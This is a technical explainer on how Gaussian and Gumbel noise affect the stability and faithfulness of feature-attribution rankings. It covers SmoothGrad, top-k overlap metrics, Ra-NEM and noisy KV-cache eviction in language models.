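# Gaussian noise and the ranking of attribution scores: stability against faithfulness

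## What is an attribution ranking, and why is it unstable?

Feature attribution techniques are used to explain a single output of a machine-learning model. They take the model and one input, such as a photograph or a loan application, and give each feature of the input, such as a pixel, word or column, an attribution score representing how much it mattered to the output. The scores for one input form an attribution map, also called a saliency map if the input is an image. Sorting the scores from highest to lowest gives a ranking, and many users read only the top of it.

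A barely visible change to the input, or a second training run on the same data, can change which features rank highest. A common remedy is to add random noise, usually from a Gaussian (normal) distribution, and average the scores over many draws, as SmoothGrad does. Checking whether the steadier ranking still describes the model requires separate tests.

### From a gradient to a top-k set

The simplest attribution score is the raw gradient. An image classifier computes a number S_c(x) for each class c from the input x and picks the class with the highest number. The raw gradient is the derivative of S_c with respect to each pixel, ∂S_c/∂x_i, without any smoothing. It represents how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the class score (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, *SmoothGrad*, 2017). Rankings usually use absolute values, so that a pixel whose brightening lowers the score counts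 as much as one whose brightening raises it. Whether to do this depends on the data. Smilkov and colleagues got clearer pictures from absolute values on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, but thought the sign was informative for handwritten digits, which are always white.

A derivative describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the input, so it can be a misleading measure of a feature's importance. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of a one-feature model, f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), at x = 1. Moving the feature from 0 to 1 raises the output by about 0.993, but the slope at 1 is only about 0.034, so the raw gradient makes the model's only feature look nearly irrelevant.

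Other methods compute scores differently. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference input to the actual one, then multiplies that average by the difference between the two inputs. In the example, this recovers the full 0.993. Grad-CAM, a method for convolutional image networks, uses gradients to weight the feature maps of a late layer, then enlarges the resulting coarse map to the size of the image. Shapley-based scores, usually computed with the tool SHAP, measure how much adding a feature changes the output, averaged over all subsets of the other features. Attention weights, the numbers a transformer uses to mix information between words, sometimes serve as scores too, although quite different weights can produce nearly the same prediction.

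All of these can return more numbers than anyone will read. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. So users keep the top-k set, the k features with the highest scores. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, and 21 of them called the set of top features the most critical piece of information in their daily work. They typically looked at the top 5 to 10. Eighteen also paid close attention to the order within that set. The scores themselves mattered less, since 24 of the 25 thought that values from different methods were not directly comparable. The sample is small, but the findings fit the way most explanation tools present their results.

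### How a small change swaps members

Keeping only the top k features makes each feature's inclusion all-or-nothing, so whether a change in score alters the explanation depends on its size relative to the gap at the cut-off. Suppose a credit model gives five features the scores 0.40, 0.25, 0.151, 0.149 and 0.05, and a loan officer keeps the top three. If the fourth score rises by 0.004, to 0.153, that feature replaces the third, and one of the three features in the explanation is new. By contrast, the first score could fall from 0.40 to 0.26, a change 35 times as large, without changing any rank.

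Small changes to the input can change the ranking. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, took 512 ImageNet photographs that a network classified correctly and randomly shifted every pixel up or down by 8 intensity levels, which left the predicted class unchanged. On average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000. This held for the raw gradient, for Integrated Gradients and for DeepLIFT, a method that compares the network's activations with those for a reference input. Perturbations designed to disturb the attribution map changed it even more.

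If the input moves by a small δ, the gradient changes by approximately Hδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the class score. In a linear model H is zero, so the gradient never changes. A deep network's class score is highly curved, and Smilkov and colleagues found that the derivative for a single pixel can fluctuate sharply between two images that look identical to a person. Ghorbani and colleagues add that the gradient is correct at both inputs, and that the model's sensitivity really does differ between them.

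Retraining the model can also change the ranking, because the initial weights, the order of the examples and the choice of data all involve chance. Ye and Farnia (2024) trained networks on two disjoint parts of ImageNet in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* and obtained visibly different gradient maps for the same test image. *RoSHAP* (2026), a proposal for more stable SHAP rankings, lists the random seed, the train-test split and the fitting procedure as causes of instability.

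In tabular data, rankings are usually unstable because features are correlated. If annual income and the ratio of debt to income carry nearly the same information, a model can use either and predict about equally well, and which one it uses may depend on the seed. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) show in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when two features are interchangeable, which one a single model ranks higher is effectively a coin flip each time the model is retrained. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings, which they regard as a lower bound.

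Finally, if the method uses random sampling, the ranking can change even when the model and input are fixed. Exact Shapley scores require the model's output for every subset of features, which takes too much computation for all but small problems. SHAP therefore works from samples, and it fills in the "absent" features with values from randomly drawn background rows. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, reran SHAP five times with 100 background rows each. For one refused loan, the first run ranked credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest, while another ranked savings, checking account status and credit history highest.

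That case is extreme. For one type of neural network, the leading feature kept first place in about 96–97% of runs on the same German credit data, but on a much larger credit dataset, two runs disagreed about the leading feature in 42.9% of comparisons. Hwang and colleagues' results also support the point about the cut-off. When they measured the distance between score vectors, almost no pair of runs differed by more than a reference level derived from randomised scores. When they compared top-three sets, up to 49% of pairs differed by more than a reference level derived from randomised rankings.

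The main source of disagreement seems to depend on the amount of data. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on the smaller datasets tested, while rerunning SHAP caused more on the larger ones. The raw gradient involves no sampling, so rerunning it on the same model causes no disagreement. SmoothGrad averages over a finite number of random draws, so rerunning it causes a little.

### Measuring the agreement between two rankings

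Stability is how little a map or ranking changes when the input, the training data or the random seed changes. Three measures of it recur in the literature.

Top-k overlap is the number of features that two top-k sets share, divided by k. Intersection over union (IoU), or the Jaccard index, divides the same number by the count of features that appear in at least one of the sets. It is stricter because every swap also enlarges the union, so an overlap of v corresponds to an IoU of v/(2 − v). Spearman's rank correlation uses all the features, replacing each score with its rank and computing the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks. It is 1 for identical orders, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for a complete reversal.

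*Certifiably Robust Interpretation via Rényi Differential Privacy* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses a three-feature example. One map gives the features the scores (1, 2, 3) and another gives them (2, 1, 2). The top two are features 2 and 3 in the first map and features 1 and 3 in the second. The maps share one of their top two features, so the top-2 overlap is 0.5, and the union has three features, so the IoU is 1/3. For the rank correlation, the tied features in the second map each get the average rank 2.5, and the correlation between (1, 2, 3) and (2.5, 1, 2.5) is 0. Software that breaks the tie arbitrarily would return 0.5 or −0.5 instead, although the top two would be the same in either case.

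The measures can differ widely on real maps. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, compared maps before and after rotation, shifting, brightening, added noise and compression. They kept only the pairs with the same predicted class, since an explanation of a different prediction ought to differ. On ImageNet, Grad-CAM had a rank correlation of 0.966, on a rescaled axis where 0.5 means no correlation, but an IoU of only 0.314 for the top 100 values. Integrated Gradients scored 0.603 and 0.060. Some of this loss occurs because rotating a photograph moves the object, so its pixels no longer line up with the old map. Even so, a high rank correlation gives little assurance that the top of the ranking is stable.

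### Fidelity and faithfulness

A stable ranking may still be wrong. A method that returned the same map for every photograph would do perfectly on all three measures without explaining anything. So we also want to know whether the scores are accurate, but researchers use similar words for two different comparisons.

Fidelity to the raw map is how close a smoothed map stays to the unsmoothed map of the same model. Ye and Farnia state in a footnote that this is what they mean by "fidelity". Faithfulness is how well the scores reflect what the model responds to. Testing it requires changing or removing features and recording what happens to the model's output.

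Fidelity and faithfulness diverge whenever the raw gradient is a poor guide to what drives the output. For the earlier function 1 − e^(−5x), averaging the slope around x = 1 with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.2 gives about 0.056 instead of 0.034. This lowers fidelity, but the new score is arguably more faithful because the feature does drive the output. In other cases, smoothing may remove real detail. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the speckle in raw gradient maps came from meaningless local variation in the derivatives, but they conceded that it might accurately show scattered pixels that the network relies on. A drop in fidelity therefore doesn't show whether smoothing has made the scores more or less faithful.

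Faithfulness also differs from looking right to a person. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives the example of a car on a road. If the classifier recognises the car partly by the road, a map that highlights the road is correct, even though the road falls outside the box a human would draw around the car.

Their alternative was a pair of curves that involve only the model. For the deletion curve, one removes pixels in order of score, highest first, by setting them to a constant value, and plots the probability of the predicted class against the fraction removed. A good ranking makes the probability fall early, so a small area under the curve is better. For the insertion curve, one starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels in the same order, so a large area is better. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) interprets a deletion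 area of 0.27 for a photograph of an albatross as meaning that about 27% of the pixels must be removed before the classifier stops recognizing the bird. This is a rule of thumb because real curves slope; it would be exact if the probability stayed at 1 and then fell to 0 in one step.

The choice of filling affects the result. Petsiuk and colleagues start insertion from a blurred image because pixels restored onto a blank canvas might form a sharp-edged oval that the classifier mistakes for a balloon. They found blurring too weak for deletion, because a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

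Both curves depend only on the order of the scores, which makes them well suited to testing a ranking. However, a half-erased photograph is unlike anything in the training data, so the probability may fall more because the image is strange than because the missing pixels were important. One way to address this is to retrain the model after removing the pixels.

### Noise on the input and noise on the scores

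SmoothGrad makes many noisy copies of the input image, computes a gradient map for each copy and averages the maps. The ranking comes from the averaged map. The original paper's subtitle, "removing noise by adding noise", refers to removing speckle from the map by adding Gaussian noise to the pixels. The standard deviation σ of the Gaussian noise is the noise level, which authors often give as a fraction of the input's value range. For pixels running from 0 to 255, a noise level of 10% means σ = 25.5.

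Other methods compute the scores once, from the unmodified input, and add noise to the scores just before sorting them. This is score noise, as opposed to the input noise of SmoothGrad.

When noise is added to the input, the model runs again on every noisy copy. The average therefore contains new information about the model's behaviour around the input, and a feature's average score can differ from its original one. Noise added to the scores contains no information about the model, and if it has mean zero, averaging enough noisy scores returns the original ones. It does change which features are selected on any single draw. A feature near the cut-off enters the top-k set on some draws but not others, and the share of draws on which it enters is its selection probability.

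## What happens when noise is added to the scores themselves?

Noise on the scores is easier to analyse than noise on the input, because the model does not run again. Suppose feature i has the score s_i, and we add to each score its own independent draw ε_i from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Feature i then outranks feature j whenever ε_j − ε_i is smaller than the gap s_i − s_j. The difference of two independent Gaussian draws is itself Gaussian, and the variances add, so its standard deviation is σ√2. This gives

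P(i outranks j) = Φ((s_i − s_j) / (σ√2)),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. Two equal scores give 50%. A gap as large as σ gives 76%, and a gap of 3σ gives 98%.

### Near-ties and clear gaps

Suppose features A, B and C have scores 0.50, 0.48 and 0.20, and σ is 0.05. A leads B by 0.02, so it outranks B with probability Φ(0.02/0.0707) = Φ(0.283), or about 61%. C outranks A only if the noise closes a gap of 0.30, which happens about once in 90,000 draws. If we keep only the top feature, we therefore select A about 61% of the time, B about 39% of the time and C almost never.

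Suppose two people each add noise once and report whether A or B scores higher. They both name A with probability 0.61² and both name B with probability 0.39², so they agree only about 52% of the time. Without noise, they would always agree. A single noisy draw makes an explanation less repeatable, and any gain in stability has to come from a summary over many draws, such as the selection probability.

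That summary does change more gradually than the plain ranking. If B's score rises from 0.48 to 0.52, the plain winner changes from A to B, while A's selection probability falls from 61% to 39%. In the earlier loan example, a rise of 0.004 in the fourth score removed the third feature from the explanation. With σ = 0.05, the same rise lowers the chance that the third feature outranks the fourth from 51% to 49%.

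The probability changes more gently as σ grows. The formula is steepest at a tie, where its slope is about 0.28/σ. With σ = 0.05, changing one score by 0.01 moves the probability by at most 5.6 percentage points, and with σ = 0.5 by at most 0.56. But enough noise will make any ranking look stable, because it makes the features hard to tell apart. At σ = 0.5, A outranks B in only 51% of draws, and even C outranks A in 34%.

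The choice of k matters too. If we keep two of the three features, the set {A, B} comes up in all but about one draw in 20,000, though the order of A and B still varies.

### Why score noise cannot correct a ranking

If the noise terms are independent and identically distributed, selection probabilities follow the order of the original scores. The proof swaps two noise terms. Suppose feature A scores higher than feature B, and consider, for any k, a draw that puts B in the top-k set but not A. If A and B swap noise terms, A's new noisy score is higher than B's old one, because the same noise is added to a higher original score. Likewise, B's new noisy score is lower than A's old one. The other features' noisy scores are unchanged, so A is now in the set and B is out.

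The swapped draw is as likely as the original, so every draw that selects B without A has an equally likely counterpart that selects A without B. Draws that select both add the same amount to both selection probabilities, so A's is at least as high as B's. This holds for every k and does not depend on the shape of the noise distribution.

The selection probabilities are guaranteed to follow the order of the scores only if the noise has the same distribution for every feature. Suppose A and B score 0.50 and 0.45 and receive no noise, while C scores 0.40 and receives noise with σ = 1. C comes first in 46% of draws and A in the rest, so B never comes first, even though it scores higher than C. Unequal noise can reorder the selection probabilities, but it does so by favoring features with more variable scores.

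It follows that score noise preserves the mistakes in a ranking along with everything else. Recall the function 1 − e^(−5x), whose slope at x = 1 is only 0.034 although its one feature drives the whole output. Add a second feature that contributes 0.05 times its value. The raw gradient gives this minor feature 0.05 and ranks it above the important one. Independent, identically distributed noise on these two scores can never make the important feature the more frequent winner. Noise on the input can, because it changes the average slope. With a noise level of 0.2, the important feature's score rises to about 0.056, the other stays at 0.05, and the ranking comes out right. (Input noise won't always help like this. It does here because the slope gets steeper on one side of x = 1 faster than it flattens on the other.)

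Averaging the noisy scores is even less useful, because the average converges to the original scores. After only 100 draws, the noise on the average has a standard deviation of 0.005, and A ranks above B 99.8% of the time.

Counting how often each feature makes the top-k set keeps more information, since a split of 61% to 39% shows a near-tie that may be worth reporting. For a pair of features, though, the formula gives the same answer without any draws. The percentage also means little unless σ measures a real uncertainty, such as the spread of a score across retrained models. If someone picks σ by hand, 61% is only another way to express the gap of 0.02. Counting top-k membership under input noise is different because the model runs on every noisy copy of the input.

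### Learning through a top-k choice

Adding noise to scores is better justified in training. Some methods learn their scores, for example by training a second network to identify which pixels a classifier needs. Gradient descent improves such a network by computing how a small change in each score would change the result. With a hard top-k choice, a small change almost always has no effect. Raising B's score from 0.48 to 0.49 leaves A the winner, so the derivative is zero, and at 0.50 the outcome jumps. *The Gating Mechanism of KV Cache Eviction* (2026) describes the selected indices as "piecewise constant in the scores".

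With noise, the same rise from 0.48 to 0.49 lifts B's selection probability from 39% to 44%. That probability is a smooth function of the scores, so it has a useful derivative everywhere, and one can estimate it without differentiating the top-k step. For Gaussian noise, the derivative of feature i's selection probability with respect to s_j equals the average of ε_j/σ² over all draws, counting a draw as zero when i is not in the top-k set. Perturbed optimisers use identities of this kind. The estimate becomes erratic when σ is small, because it divides by σ², but a large σ produces a smoothed selection that no longer resembles the hard top-k selection.

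A hard choice also creates a feedback loop. If each training step raises the scores of the features currently in the top-k set, those features stay in the set and their scores rise again at the next step. A feature just below the cut-off is never tried, so its score isn't raised, however useful it would have been. Features that led at the start, perhaps only because of the random initial weights, can then keep their places. This could reasonably be called "deterministic overfitting", but the phrase has no agreed meaning in this literature, and *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026), which trains a ranking method with score noise, does not use it.

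*Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2025) builds such a loop on purpose. It ranks training examples, instead of input features, by how much each one influenced a given output. Each example's score is a sum of contributions from different groups of the model's parameters, and the method learns one weight per group. The objective is the average of the k highest scores divided by the overall size of all the scores, and the top k are picked again at every step using the latest weights. The hard selection does not block the gradient here, because the objective includes the selected scores themselves, but the learned weights depend on which examples rank highest at each step.

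This can go wrong if many of the top-scoring examples are ranked too high. Li and colleagues evaluate a set of scores by the rank correlation between its predictions and the outputs of models retrained on random halves of the data. On a set of synthetic Pokémon images, the unweighted version of TracIn, an attribution method, reached 9.3%. Using weights learned with k = 100 lowered this to 6.2%. They attribute the drop to a larger k letting in examples with no real influence.

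They also added Gaussian noise to the contributions before computing the top-k objective, as a stress test that they did not expect to improve anything. They scaled the noise for each parameter group to a multiple of the standard deviation of that group's contributions, and used clean scores for evaluation. For TracIn on an image transformer, the learned weights performed almost as well with noise at ten times the standard deviation as with none, and lost their advantage only beyond about thirty times. On an image generator, one method, JourneyTRAK, stayed above its unweighted baseline up to ten times the standard deviation.

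This tolerance probably has two causes. First, for any one output, the total noise has the same distribution for every training example, so by the swapping argument the more influential examples still enter the top k more often. Second, only a few weights are learned from many examples, so most of the noise averages out. The result shows that a top-k objective can work with noisy scores, but it is not evidence that noise improves the learned ranking.

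### The Gumbel top-k trick

Many methods that add noise in training use the Gumbel distribution instead of the Gaussian. A Gumbel sample is G = −log(−log U), where U is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The distribution has a mean of about 0.577, a standard deviation of about 1.28 and a longer upper tail.

The trick, which Møller and colleagues take from Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019), treats the scores as unnormalised log-probabilities, so feature i has probability p_i = e^(s_i) / Σ_j e^(s_j). It adds an independent Gumbel draw to every score, sorts the sums, and keeps the k largest. This gives an ordered random sample of k features from the distribution p, without replacement. Feature i takes first place with probability p_i, and each later place goes to one of the remaining features in proportion to their probabilities.

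This is because each feature acts like an alarm clock that rings after a random time. The quantity −log U is an exponential waiting time with rate 1. Dividing it by e^(s_i) gives an exponential waiting time with rate e^(s_i), and s_i + G_i is the negative logarithm of that result. The largest noisy score therefore belongs to the clock that rings first. The probability that clock i rings first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is p_i. Exponential waiting times are memoryless, so once the first clock has rung, the rest behave as though they had just started.

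Suppose three features have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and k is 2. The chance of drawing the first feature and then the second is 0.5 × 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.30. The reverse order has probability 0.3 × 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2) ≈ 0.21, so this pair forms the top-2 set about 51% of the time. Adding up all the cases gives the three features selection probabilities of about 84%, 68% and 49%, which rank the same way as their scores, as the swapping proof requires.

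For a single pair of features, Gumbel and Gaussian noise give nearly the same result. If we scale Gumbel noise to a standard deviation of 0.05, A outranks B in 63% of draws, compared with 61% for Gaussian noise. Gumbel noise is useful because the probability of a whole ordered selection has an exact formula, the product of the successive shares. *Neural Garbage Collection* (2026) uses this formula to train a language model to delete parts of its own memory. The model samples which blocks to keep, and if the outcome is good, training raises the probability of that selection. This works even though the deletion itself is not differentiable.

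An older method, Learning to Explain or L2X (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018), used Gumbel noise to train a network that picks the important features of an input. It replaced the hard choice of a single feature with a smoothed version, the Gumbel softmax, and repeated the draw k times. Separate draws can pick the same feature, so the result contains at most k different features. Møller and colleagues point out that the amount of computation grows in proportion to k and the original experiments used values of k only between 4 and 10. The top-k trick needs a single sort for any k, which makes it practical for images with tens of thousands of pixels.

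### Ra-NEM

Møller and colleagues apply the trick to attribution in a method called Ra-NEM, short for Ranking Neural Explanation Mask. They leave the image classifier unchanged and train a second network, which reads the classifier's internal layers and gives each pixel a score. For each training image, the procedure is as follows:

1. Pick a random number k between 1 and the number of pixels.
2. Add Gumbel noise to the scores and keep the k highest pixels.
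3. Fill in the other pixels with zeros, a blurred copy of the image or random noise.
4. Run the classifier on the result and record the probability of the class it originally predicted.
5. Adjust the second network to raise that probability.

Because k is random, the average result over many steps approximates the area under the insertion curve. Training therefore almost directly optimises performance on the kind of test that Petsiuk and colleagues proposed for judging rankings.

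The noise doesn't supply the gradient here, because the choice of k pixels is still hard after any single draw. So Møller and colleagues run the classifier with the hard choice but compute the gradient as if each pixel's inclusion were a smooth S-shaped function of its distance from the cut-off. That substitution would work without any noise. The noise varies which pixels near the cut-off are visible, so the second network learns what each of them contributes.

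Ra-NEM uses noise only during training. After that it produces one fixed map for each image, so its users never see a selection probability. *LKV* (2026), a method for trimming a language model's memory, also limits noise to training. It adds Gumbel noise to its scores and gradually moves from soft to hard selection during training, then applies a plain top-k to the raw scores in use.

Møller and colleagues compared Ra-NEM with eight other methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four classifiers: three convolutional networks (ResNet50, ConvNeXt and VGG16) and a transformer (ViT). Their faithfulness score is the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve. Their sensitivity score measures how much a little input noise changes a map, so lower scores are better.

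| Method | Faithfulness | Sensitivity to input noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.494 | 0.152 |
| Information Bottleneck Attribution | 0.455 | 0.189 |
| NEMt | 0.423 | 0.435 |
| RISE | 0.422 | 0.362 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.390 | 0.599 |
| Smooth Pixel Mask | 0.386 | 0.730 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.374 | 1.298 |
| Grad-SHAP | 0.343 | 1.350 |
| Raw gradient | 0.294 | 1.332 |

Ra-NEM was the most faithful method on ResNet50, ConvNeXt and ViT, but on VGG16 it scored 0.395 and came fifth, well behind RISE at 0.532. For some VGG16 images it confused the foreground with the background. Its lead in sensitivity over Information Bottleneck Attribution is also smaller than the overall averages suggest. Information Bottleneck Attribution ran only on the three convolutional networks, where it averages 0.189 and Ra-NEM averages 0.184.

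Another problem is that Ra-NEM trains on nearly the same measure it is scored on, while most of its rivals do not. Møller and colleagues also tried a different measure, the share of the image one must blank out before the predicted class changes. On ResNet50 this was 17% for Ra-NEM and 24% for RISE, and on ConvNeXt it was 21% and 44%. Ra-NEM's lower shares are encouraging, but blanking out pixels in order of score is still close to what it trains on.

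We cannot tell from the experiments how much of this is due to the noise, because they include no version of Ra-NEM trained without it. The supplement varies other things, some of which matter a lot. On ResNet50, training with one random k per image gave a faithfulness of 0.520, and training with six gave 0.607. RISE scored 0.568 on that network, so Ra-NEM's lead over it there depends on how many values of k are used in training. Five repeat trainings with the standard settings gave scores from 0.581 to 0.602.

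The closest noise-free comparison is NEMt, an earlier method from the same group. It trains an identical second network without the Gumbel step, and on ResNet50 it reached a faithfulness of 0.505. But NEMt also uses partial masks instead of all-or-nothing ones, and it searches for one sufficient set of pixels instead of ranking them all, so any of these changes could explain the difference in faithfulness between it and Ra-NEM. NEMt was also less sensitive to input noise than Ra-NEM on ResNet50, at 0.169 against 0.204. This suggests that much of the stability comes from having a trained network predict the map, whether or not its training involved noise.

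### Noise before choosing which tokens to keep

Language models allow more direct tests of how noise affects a top-k choice. As a model processes text, it stores two vectors, a key and a value, for every token (a word or part of a word) in a KV cache, which grows with the length of the text. To save memory, many systems keep only the vectors of the k tokens with the highest scores and delete the rest. The scores are usually based on how much attention each token has received from later tokens. A poor choice makes the model's answers measurably worse.

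*Keyformer* (Adnan, Arunkumar and colleagues, 2024) adds Gumbel noise to the attention values before normalising them into scores. It sums each token's scores over the generation steps and keeps the tokens with the highest totals, along with a window of recent tokens. It is one of the few papers to compare types of noise. The table gives its ROUGE-2 results (the overlap in word pairs with a reference summary) for news summaries written with 60% of the cache. The Gaussian noise had the same mean and variance as the Gumbel noise, and "constant" means adding the same number to every attention value.

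| Added to the attention values | MPT-7B | GPT-J-6B | Cerebras-GPT-6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.38 | 18.87 | 12.73 |
| Constant | 7.56 | 12.49 | 8.98 |
| Gaussian noise | 10.17 | 14.53 | 9.54 |
| Gumbel noise | 17.57 | 19.44 | 15.25 |

Gumbel noise appears to help a little and Gaussian noise to do great harm, but the "constant" row gives reason to doubt this. Softmax normalisation divides e^(x_i) by the sum of all such terms, so adding the same constant to every value multiplies the top and bottom by the same factor and changes nothing. "Constant" and "none" should therefore give identical results, yet on MPT-7B they differ by almost nine points. The "none" row comes from an older method, H2O, so the two rows must differ in something besides the noise, and we don't know how much of the gap between Gumbel and "none" has the same cause.

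The gap between Gumbel and Gaussian noise is also surprising, since the two give similar pairwise probabilities. Gumbel's longer upper tail could matter once the scores pass through a softmax and accumulate. Adnan and colleagues explain the gap by saying that the Gumbel distribution is skewed towards the first tokens of a text, but this does not hold for independent draws, which have the same distribution at every position.

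Chang, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Value-Aware Stochastic KV Cache Eviction for Reasoning Models*. They took an existing method that keeps the tokens that recently received the most attention, and replaced its hard top-k choice with random sampling in proportion to the same scores. With room for 512 tokens, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 64.3% to 70.9%, compared with 88.4% with the whole cache. Reserving a few places for tokens chosen at random made little difference, with accuracies between 63.4% and 65.6%, so the gain required the scores.

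They also tested a method that computes its scores through a random Gaussian projection of the keys and values. Drawing a new projection at each deletion, instead of keeping one throughout, raised accuracy from 78.6% to 87.6%. Each projection measures the tokens from a new angle, so the scores contain new information about them. This method therefore doesn't add score noise in the sense used here, even though it uses Gaussian numbers.

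Noise cannot correct a ranking, but sampling still helps, mainly because the cache goes through many rounds of deletion and a deleted token never comes back. In *Forget Without Compromise*, Duong, Le and colleagues (2026) prove that under a hard top-k choice, a token survives only if it makes the cut in every round. Under weighted sampling, its chance of survival is the product of its chances in the individual rounds, which never reaches zero as long as its score stays positive. Their sampling rule, in its basic form, is the Gumbel top-k trick applied to the logarithms of the scores. *A Probabilistic Interpretation of KV Cache Eviction* (2026) describes the same trade-off in statistical terms: a deterministic choice has no variance, but its bias can be arbitrarily large.

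This result leaves out the risk that sampling will drop a token that always scores well. A hard choice would keep that token every time, but sampling with a 99% chance of survival per round gives it only a 37% chance of lasting 100 rounds. Whether sampling is worth this risk depends on how much the scores fluctuate, and the experiments of Duong and colleagues do not settle the question. Their method beat several hard top-k methods by wide margins on long-text retrieval, for instance scoring 90.2% against H2O's 71.6% on Llama-3.1-8B. But it also used a new score, and their main ablations don't separate the effect of the score from that of the sampling.

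An experiment with entirely random scores suggests that the ranking itself may matter less than the design of these methods implies. *Random Attention* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) always kept the user's prompt and gave every other token a random score. In 60 comparisons with scored methods, across three models and several reasoning tasks, random selection was significantly better in 31 and significantly worse in one. On a set of harder mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B got 87.4% right with random selection and 80.9% with the method of Chang and colleagues. The result depended on protecting the prompt, and accuracy with random selection fell to 45.9% when the prompt was not protected.

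Wang and colleagues explain this by redundancy. A model that reasons at length keeps repeating information it still needs, so a random sample of tokens usually contains a copy. This fits Chang and colleagues' view that sampling helps by keeping a more varied set of tokens rather than by ranking them better. When Wang and colleagues mentioned a passcode once and asked for it much later, random selection never recovered it. Chang and colleagues' method recovered it in 34% of cases, and R-KV, a deterministic method that favours tokens unlike the rest, in 84%. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph often duplicate each other, as the reasoning steps do, but a column in a loan application can be more like the passcode, which appeared only once.

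## How does SmoothGrad change a ranking?

SmoothGrad adds noise to the input and runs the model again on every noisy copy, so its noise, unlike noise added to the scores, can change the order of the average scores.

### The 2017 algorithm

Smilkov and colleagues compute a smoothed map for an input x and a class c as follows:

1. Choose a noise level σ and a number of copies n.
2. Make n copies of x and add independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ to every input value.
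3. Compute the raw gradient of the class score S_c at each copy.
4. Average the n gradient maps, feature by feature.

The smoothed map is (1/n) Σ_k ∇S_c(x + ε_k), where ε_k is the noise on copy k. Each pixel's score is the average, over the n noisy copies, of the derivative with respect to that pixel. This does not blur the photograph or mix the scores of neighbouring pixels. The class c is the same for every copy, even if the model would assign some copies to another class.

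Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise of 10–20% of the value range, though the best level varied from image to image. They saw little change in the maps beyond 50 copies. Bacha and George (2025) still use 10% noise and 50 copies in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, which presents a method for tracing predictions back to regions of training images.

Smilkov and colleagues based the recommendations on visual inspection because they had no ground truth to compare against. For a random sample of 200 images, they checked whether the highlights stayed on the object and, when an image had two objects, whether the maps for the two classes differed. SmoothGrad's maps looked more coherent than those from the raw gradient and Integrated Gradients, especially for objects on a plain background. But a map can stay on the object without matching what the model uses, so this comparison is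 weak evidence about the ranking.

The SmoothGrad paper suggests capping the scores at the 99th percentile for display, so that a few extreme pixels don't leave the rest of the picture black. This would damage a ranking because every pixel above the cap, about 500 in a 224 by 224 map, would tie for first place. The top-k set therefore has to come from the uncapped scores.

The SmoothGrad paper attributes the speckle in raw maps to meaningless fluctuations in the derivatives, but concedes that the speckle might be meaningful. Its evidence is that one pixel's derivatives change sharply between two near-identical images, which shows that the derivatives fluctuate but not that the fluctuations are meaningless. The paper also allows that SmoothGrad might sharpen maps for some other reason, such as noise affecting some textures more than others.

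### The gradient of a blurred model

We can say exactly what the average converges to as n grows. Let f be the model's output for the class in question, and let f_σ(x) be the average of f(x + ε) over all possible noise draws. Since the derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives,

∇f_σ(x) = E[∇f(x + ε)].

With unlimited noisy copies of the input, SmoothGrad therefore gives the ordinary gradient of a different model, whose output at each input is a weighted average of the original model's outputs nearby. *AdaptGrad* (2024) describes SmoothGrad as a random-sampling estimate of a convolution, which blurs a function much as it would blur a photograph. The noise level σ sets the width of the blur. *GLIME* (2023) shows that the scores return to the raw gradient as σ shrinks to zero.

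*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) derives a second formula for the same limit. If a is a noisy copy of the input, feature i's score is the covariance of f(a) and a_i, divided by σ². This is also the feature's slope in a least-squares linear fit to the outputs at the noisy copies. So a smoothed score measures how much the output tends to rise with the feature across a neighbourhood of width σ, and one could estimate it without computing derivatives.

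Averaging a finite number of copies leaves some sampling error. If a feature's derivative has standard deviation s across the noisy copies, the average of n copies has standard deviation s/√n, so halving the error takes four times as many copies. Agarwal and colleagues prove a bound of the same form, in which the required n grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. In their experiments, SmoothGrad and the least-squares fit agreed closely after about 100 copies, far fewer than the bound requires. But their networks were small and had at most 15 features, so that number may not apply to images.

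The leftover error acts like noise added to the scores, except that its size differs between features. It is zero for a feature with a constant effect, but a feature whose derivative varies a lot can still change rank from one SmoothGrad run to the next.

### An example where the order reverses

For example, in the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 0.2·sin(10x₂), the output rises steadily with x₁, while x₂ adds a steep oscillation between −0.2 and 0.2. The raw gradient is (1, 2cos(10x₂)), which equals (1, 2) at x₂ = 0, so the second feature ranks first there.

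With noise of σ = 0.2, three of the copies might have x₂ at 0.05, −0.15 and 0.25. The second feature's derivatives are then 1.76, 0.14 and −1.60, which average 0.10 because the positive and negative values nearly cancel. Averaged over all possible draws, Gaussian noise multiplies the cosine by e^(−50σ²), which here is e^(−2), or about 0.135. The smoothed scores are therefore about (1, 0.27), and the first feature ranks first.

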